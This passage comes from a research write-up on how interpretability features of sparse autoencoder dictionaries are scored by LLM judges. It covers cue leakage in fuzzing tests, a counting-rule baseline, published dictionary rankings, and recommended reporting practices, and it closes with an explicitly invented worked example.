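Chen looked for signs that the scorers on Neuronpedia had used the cues. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference on the same excerpts was only 4 points, which could be chance. Gemini may have used the position cue, but excerpts with off-centre peaks could also be harder for it to judge. Neither model was less likely to accept activating excerpts that had the same number of marks as the non-activating ones, so there is no sign that either model counted the marks.

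He also removed the cues by giving each non-activating excerpt the mark pattern of an activating one. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, while the score from a local copy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by 0.001. This is strong evidence that Llama's fuzzing scores did not depend on the number or position of the marks. He could not run the same test on Gemini 2.0 Flash because it was no longer available.

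Chen did not show that any published ranking is wrong. Paulo and colleagues had reported that a Gemma dictionary of 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher in fuzzing than one of 16,000. When Chen removed the cues, the gap changed by only 0.004. This is weak support for the original ranking, because his copy of Llama had scored the smaller dictionary slightly higher even with the cues. The counting rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger dictionary, so a scorer that counted marks would have understated the published gap.

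Jev's rankings of the 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on the new text had a Spearman correlation of 0.73. Chen's preplanned test found no proof that the cue reordered features. But he could not tell whether the test would have detected a reordering, because a cue he planted raised the scores without changing the order much. Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's excerpts than on the new text, and a follow-up experiment traced the difference to shorter excerpts, not to centring.

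### Rules for comparing two dictionaries

Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of activating examples and how those examples were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. They recommend repeating the evaluation on several draws and being cautious if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap of the top features is less than twice what would be expected by chance.

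Chen recommends that researchers report the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation next to every explanation score, cut excerpts at random positions, and give non-activating excerpts the same kinds of marks as activating ones. For simulation, they should also report the correlation within excerpts. When they recompute activations, they need to keep the start-of-text marker. The median correlation between GPT-2's recomputed activations on the stored excerpts and Neuronpedia's was 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it.

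Suppose a researcher has trained dictionaries A and B, and A scores 0.03 higher in fuzzing. She uses the same corpus, explainer and scorer for both, and gets these invented results:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, original marks | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Counting rule, original marks | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Fuzzing, matched marks | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Counting rule, matched marks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled explanations, matched marks | 0.51 | 0.50 |
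| ICC across five draws | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Overlap of top tens, relative to chance | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The counting rule gives A a score 0.04 higher with the original marks, so the marks alone could explain A's lead. When the marks are matched, the rule is useless, but A still leads by 0.02. Shuffled explanations score low, which shows that the scorer is using the real ones.

She then repeats the comparison on five draws, each with new texts and 500 new features per dictionary. A's lead is 0.02, 0.04, 0, 0.02 and 0.02, which averages 0.02 with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.002 to 0.038, so A is probably slightly ahead on this corpus. To calculate the ICC and the overlap, she also scores a fixed set of 100 features per dictionary on every draw. Both measures fall below van der Ben and colleagues' thresholds, so she shouldn't publish a list of A's ten best-explained features. But they concern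 single features, and a low ICC alone doesn't invalidate a difference between averages that holds up across draws.

She still doesn't know why A is ahead. If A also does better in intruder detection, its features are probably clearer. If it doesn't, the explainer may have described them better. Clearer features may also be simpler ones that respond to single tokens, so Heap and colleagues recommend adding randomised baselines and a measure of how abstract the features are.
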